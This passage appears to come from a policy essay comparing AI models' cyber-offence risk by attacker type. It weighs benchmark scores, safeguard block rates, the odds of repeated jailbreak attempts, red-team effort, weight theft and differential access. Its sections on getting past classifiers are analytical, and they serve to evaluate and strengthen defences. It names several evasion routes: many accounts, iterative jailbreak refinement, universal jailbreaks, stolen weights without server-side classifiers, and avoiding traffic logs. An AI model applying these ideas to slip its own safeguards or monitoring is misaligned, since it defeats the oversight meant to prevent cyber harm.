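4. Add the cost of each attempt, how often safeguards block it and how likely someone is to notice.
5. Judge how long the restriction will last.

Most cases involve one of four kinds of attacker. An unverified user has an ordinary account. A verified insider has approval to use a less restricted version, or has taken over an approved user's account. A weight thief has copied a closed model from the developer's servers. A downloader runs an open-weight model on their own or rented machines.

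A model's name isn't enough to identify a configuration. Fable 5 was meant to pass flagged requests to the newest Opus model. Anthropic reports that in September, its successor, Fable 5.1, still passed them to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, rather than to the newer Opus 5, which is much better at writing exploits. Anyone who assumed that the fallback had kept up with new releases would have overestimated the capabilities available to the public.

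Models need to be compared on the same version of a test, as scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, show. Epoch AI lists a score of 36.7% for Mythos 5, from the June launch post. In July, Anthropic reported 47.0% for the same model on a set of nine challenges, and 33.7% for Opus 5. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by 13 points on the July scores, but would seem to trail by only 3 if the June score were used for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8's score also rose between the two dates, from 16.6% to 24.4%, so the test or its setup probably changed. Only the July scores are suitable for comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

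Cost can change which model an attacker prefers. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. For work that both do reliably, an attacker could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus run, but the lower price doesn't help with tasks that DeepSeek can't do at all.

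The chance of detection matters most when a failed attempt leaves a trace, as it does for an approved customer under monitoring or anyone attacking a live network.

A restriction can end when a rival publishes an open model of similar skill, someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards, or the developer loosens its own rules, as Anthropic did when it let every user search source code for flaws. Anyone comparing models should state which of these seems likely to happen first.

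### Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3

The end of July 2026 is a good date for a worked example. Anthropic had released Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5 was back on sale, and Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5. Kimi K3's weights were due by then, and TechInformed later confirmed that Moonshot had released them.

The table gives the published results for each type of skill. Testers switched off the safeguards of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. They tested Kimi K3 with whatever safeguards it had, which did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

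| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5, default | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: OSS-Fuzz, any memory flaw | 80.0% | 79.4% | No result | No result |
| Exploiting: ExploitBench, share of capabilities | 78% | 70% | No score; 407 of 410 runs flagged | 32% |
| Full attacks: "The Last Ones" completed | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | No result | 1 of 10 |
| Full attacks: CyScenarioBench | 47.0% | 33.7% | No result | At least one success; no rate published |

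Missing results matter as much as the scores. Kimi K3 has no published result on OSS-Fuzz, and one can't be inferred from its weak exploit writing, because some models are much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Irregular reports that Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, but made meaningful progress. It gives no rate to compare with the other models.

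The nearest substitute for Fable 5 is again Opus 4.8, which scored 40% on ExploitBench with safeguards off. That score is an upper estimate for users who don't try to evade the blocks. Kimi K3's 32% comes from separate tests by UK AISI and CAISI, so the 8-point gap between it and Opus 4.8 means little. The 38-point gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 5 is too large for differences between testers to explain.

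The next table uses these results to show which of the four models is most useful to each attacker for each kind of work. For an attacker with only one model, the table shows what is known about that model.

| Attacker | Models within reach | Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified user who doesn't try to evade safeguards | Fable 5, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Probably Opus 5, in source code | Kimi K3, though it completed no browser exploit | Probably Kimi K3 |
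| Verified insider at a Glasswing partner | All four | Mythos 5 or Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 or Opus 5 |
| Weight thief | Whichever weights they stole | Little difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Little difference on small, weak networks |
| Downloader | Kimi K3 | No result | Partial exploits; effect of retraining unknown | One success in ten attempts |

Opus 5 is probably the best of the four for an unverified user who wants to find flaws, because Anthropic allows such users to look for them in source code and the model is very good at it. Its 79.4% on OSS-Fuzz slightly overstates what that user would get, because the benchmark also tests whether the model can start building an exploit, which the default safeguards would probably block. For writing exploits, Kimi K3 beats two much stronger models only because they refuse. But an attacker who directly asked any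 of the three for a complete browser exploit would have got nothing usable.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ greatly for an unverified user, but they share the same weights, so someone who stole either would get the same model. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers and the thief would not get them, so only Anthropic's training choices could still limit what the thief gets. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so a thief would gain less from it, at least until they retrained it.

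Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to steal them or pass vetting, but still has to run the model. Even heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100 chips can hold in memory. Many attackers would have to rent that hardware or pay a company that hosts the model, and the provider could notice them. A state or a well-funded criminal group would have much less trouble running the model.

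An insider who fears discovery might prefer Kimi K3, even though it is weaker, because Anthropic keeps records of traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days.

These answers were soon out of date. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and someone who downloaded them could then do about as well on simulated network attacks as a Glasswing partner could in July, though perhaps not as well at writing exploits.

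Anthropic's models changed too. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of Firefox runs but found memory flaws in 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, about the same share as before. Fable 5.1 still fell back to Opus 4.8, so approved users' advantage over the public in writing exploits grew even though the access rules hadn't changed. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another pair with shared weights, priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than in June. A December comparison would need these versions, their prices and the October access tiers.

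### Why a block rate is not a risk discount

Multiplying a model's score by the share of requests its safeguards let through roughly estimates how often a large group of people would succeed if each asked once and gave up. Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 88.4% of Firefox runs, so if Fable 5's classifiers stopped 99% of such requests, Fable 5's score would be about 0.9%, a hundredth of Mythos 5's. But that figure is a poor guide to how much safer Fable 5 would be against an attacker who keeps trying and needs only one success.

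Suppose safeguards block each attempt with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the developer closes the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

| Share of attempts blocked | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
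| 90% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 10 helps about as much as improving the block rate from 99% to 99.9%. Closing accounts can therefore be as useful as a much better classifier, but only if the attacker can't easily open new ones. Someone with ten accounts and ten attempts on each again has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. This is one reason to check users' identities even when they don't want special permissions.

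Real attempts aren't independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk when the same defence stops every attempt for the same reason. If a classifier reliably recognises ransomware, a hundred similar requests may be little more likely to succeed than one. In Anthropic's public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts on safeguards similar to Fable 5's. With an independent 1% chance each, about 1,000 would have succeeded, but the contest produced only two successful jailbreaks.

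A similar test of Opus 5 is less conclusive. Anthropic reports that the testing firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 150 times on each of its example tasks, and the attacker completed none of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would still fail all 150 attempts on a single task about 22% of the time. Failures across many tasks would be much stronger evidence, unless the attacker failed them all for the same reason.

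The calculation also overstates the risk when an attack needs several blocked steps. If five requests must all get through, and each has an independent 1% chance, the attacker succeeds in one full attempt out of ten billion. This helps explain why the long agentic tasks that Anthropic emphasised in training its classifiers are harder to complete than single questions.

But the calculation understates the risk when attackers learn as they go. They can use each failure to work out what to change, and they can often reuse what works. Their chance of success may be close to zero for days and then become high for every later request. Anthropic reported that AISI's testers made this kind of progress on Fable 5 by extending an approach that worked on single questions to several steps of a longer task. For an attacker who had found an approach that worked at every step, the five-step figure of one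 in ten billion would be far too low.

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it too, so the block rate falls for everyone until the developer fixes the flaw. An average block rate from a month without such a jailbreak would not reflect this risk. A block rate for one technique, such as Anthropic's figure for the one in Amazon's report, does not apply to other techniques.

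It would be more useful to know how much skilled work an attacker needs to get the first useful result, how many other tasks the same approach works on, and how soon the developer notices. Anthropic's outside testers provide some evidence on the first question. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one task, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work readily on others. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none.

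Even these figures don't show which models have stronger safeguards. AISI warned that the time it needed for Fable 5 isn't a measure of relative robustness, because its testers also had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task. In a fair comparison, the same testers would spend the same number of hours on each model, with equally familiar tools.

### Ceiling, deployed product or added harm

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about which model is more dangerous because they use different standards. Some judge a model by the most it can do, some by the product customers actually get, and some by how much more harm attackers can do with it than without it.

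One view is that models should be compared by their **capability ceiling**, the best result with safeguards off, because safeguards can fail and someone can steal the weights. Anthropic uses such results for its formal risk tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques, but large operations still depend on people. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay in a network. The tier helps Anthropic decide which protections it needs before releasing a model broadly. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were both in Tier 1, though Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2.

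The best objection to the ceiling is that it doesn't account for safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same rating, although one blocks exploit writing and the other performs it for approved users. A developer judged only by the ceiling would have less reason to pay for good classifiers. Defenders of the ceiling can reply that it is meant to show how much protection a model needs, not how much danger it currently poses. Developers can then choose safeguards to match the model's capabilities before anyone tries to misuse it.

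That reply is convincing for decisions about guarding weights and building safeguards, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a criminal could do with Fable 5 this week. The tiers are also too broad for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 stayed in the same tier as Mythos 5, even though it wrote 222 complete ExploitBench exploits and Mythos 5 wrote 132.

One reason to judge models by the deployed product is that most attackers have to use what they can buy or download. None of the cyber misuse cases that Anthropic published in September involved Fable or Mythos. Judging the product also rewards developers for safeguards that work.

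But the most capable attackers may matter more than the typical one. Linder and colleagues argue that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of cyber harm. If so, a product that stops 99% of attackers could still allow most of the damage, because the remaining 1% may be the most capable. A product can also change overnight, as Fable 5 did in June.

Testers can answer much of this objection by having skilled people attack the product for a fixed time and dating the result. They would then be measuring what a capable attacker can get, not just what a careless one can get with a plain request. They still can't rule out a jailbreak that nobody has found yet, so a good result for the product doesn't justify guarding the weights less carefully.

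A model adds no harm if it only does what older models already do, even if its output looks alarming. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses the same principle. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools is rated 0, regardless of the other criteria.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

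This moving baseline is also the approach's main weakness. Suppose five developers each release a model that lets attackers complete 4 more tasks out of 100 than the previous one (the numbers are invented). Each developer can truthfully say its release added little, but together the releases have added 20 tasks. OpenAI's researchers warned of a similar problem when they tested gpt-oss in 2025. Availability is also a matter of degree. An attack that an expert could get from an older model in a week becomes a different kind of threat once a beginner can get it in an hour.

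One reply is to use two baselines. Comparing the new model with those available on its release day shows what this developer's decision changed, while comparing it with those available a year earlier shows how much help attackers have gained from all of that year's releases together. In the invented example, the first figure is 4 and the second could be as high as 20. A government deciding how quickly hospitals need to install updates should care more about the second figure, even if no single company is to blame for it.

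For Fable 5 in June, the three approaches give very different results. Its ceiling was the highest Anthropic had measured. Unless the user defeated the classifiers, the product was at most about as useful for writing exploits as Opus 4.8, and it added almost nothing to what the user could get by buying Opus 4.8 directly.

The deployed product is the best starting point for comparing what attackers can do now, provided that skilled testers have tried to get past its safeguards. The added harm shows whether the release made a difference, and the ceiling shows how much worse things would get if the safeguards failed. Combining the three into one score would hide which of them had changed.

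### Counting the benefit to defenders

So far the procedure measures only what attackers gain. A developer that used nothing else would block everything, including the work that gets flaws fixed. Anthropic's jailbreak scale has the same limit, because none of its four criteria measures what defenders gain. Developers can reasonably leave that out when deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but not when deciding whether to allow a use.

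Anthropic decides which uses to allow partly by whether defenders or attackers benefit more. It argues that defenders gain more when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, so it tries to leave most flaw-finding open. In Fable 5, however, it aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. It also prohibits evading security software and moving data out of a network, even though defenders regularly practise both, because they can do so much harm.

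Linder and colleagues suggest adding up defensive value over many users but judging offensive risk by what a single answer could do. If an answer could support several attacks, they allow a developer to use either the average harm or the worst case.

That choice can decide the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that opening a capability to everyone saves 10,000 organisations $1,000 each, or $10 million in total, but might also let one group cause $500 million in damage. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million and opening access looks worthwhile. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $15 million, which exceeds the benefit. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance here. A developer that judged by the worst case would refuse to open access in both cases.

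Harm and benefit can't be totaled precisely, but both should be judged by what a stronger model adds to what weaker models can already do. If Opus 4.8 would have found a flaw anyway, a stronger model that also finds it has helped defenders very little. This weakens the case for giving everyone the strongest model for routine scanning and strengthens the case for giving it to maintainers whose code has already been searched with older tools.

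It also makes sense to count flaws fixed rather than flaws found, because a defender benefits only once users have installed the repair, while an attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level skill became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. A release that doubles the number of flaws reported without speeding up repairs might help attackers more than that number suggests.

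Differential access, the approach behind Project Glasswing, gives defenders the capability first to increase their share. Its value depends on who gets access and how quickly they act. If members maintain widely used software, many people outside the programme benefit, because a single fix in a browser reaches everyone who updates it. A company that uses its access only to protect its own network doesn't provide that wider benefit. This is a reason to admit maintainers of shared software before large companies with their own security teams, even if the companies would pay more.

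Developers can also help defenders without helping attackers by making their classifiers more accurate. Anthropic found that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's while blocking significantly less defensive coding. Part of this reduction came from allowing users to look for flaws in source code, but Anthropic also reports fewer mistaken blocks on patching and incident response. Fable 5.1 also blocked less defensive work than Fable 5, but it still blocked more than Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model.
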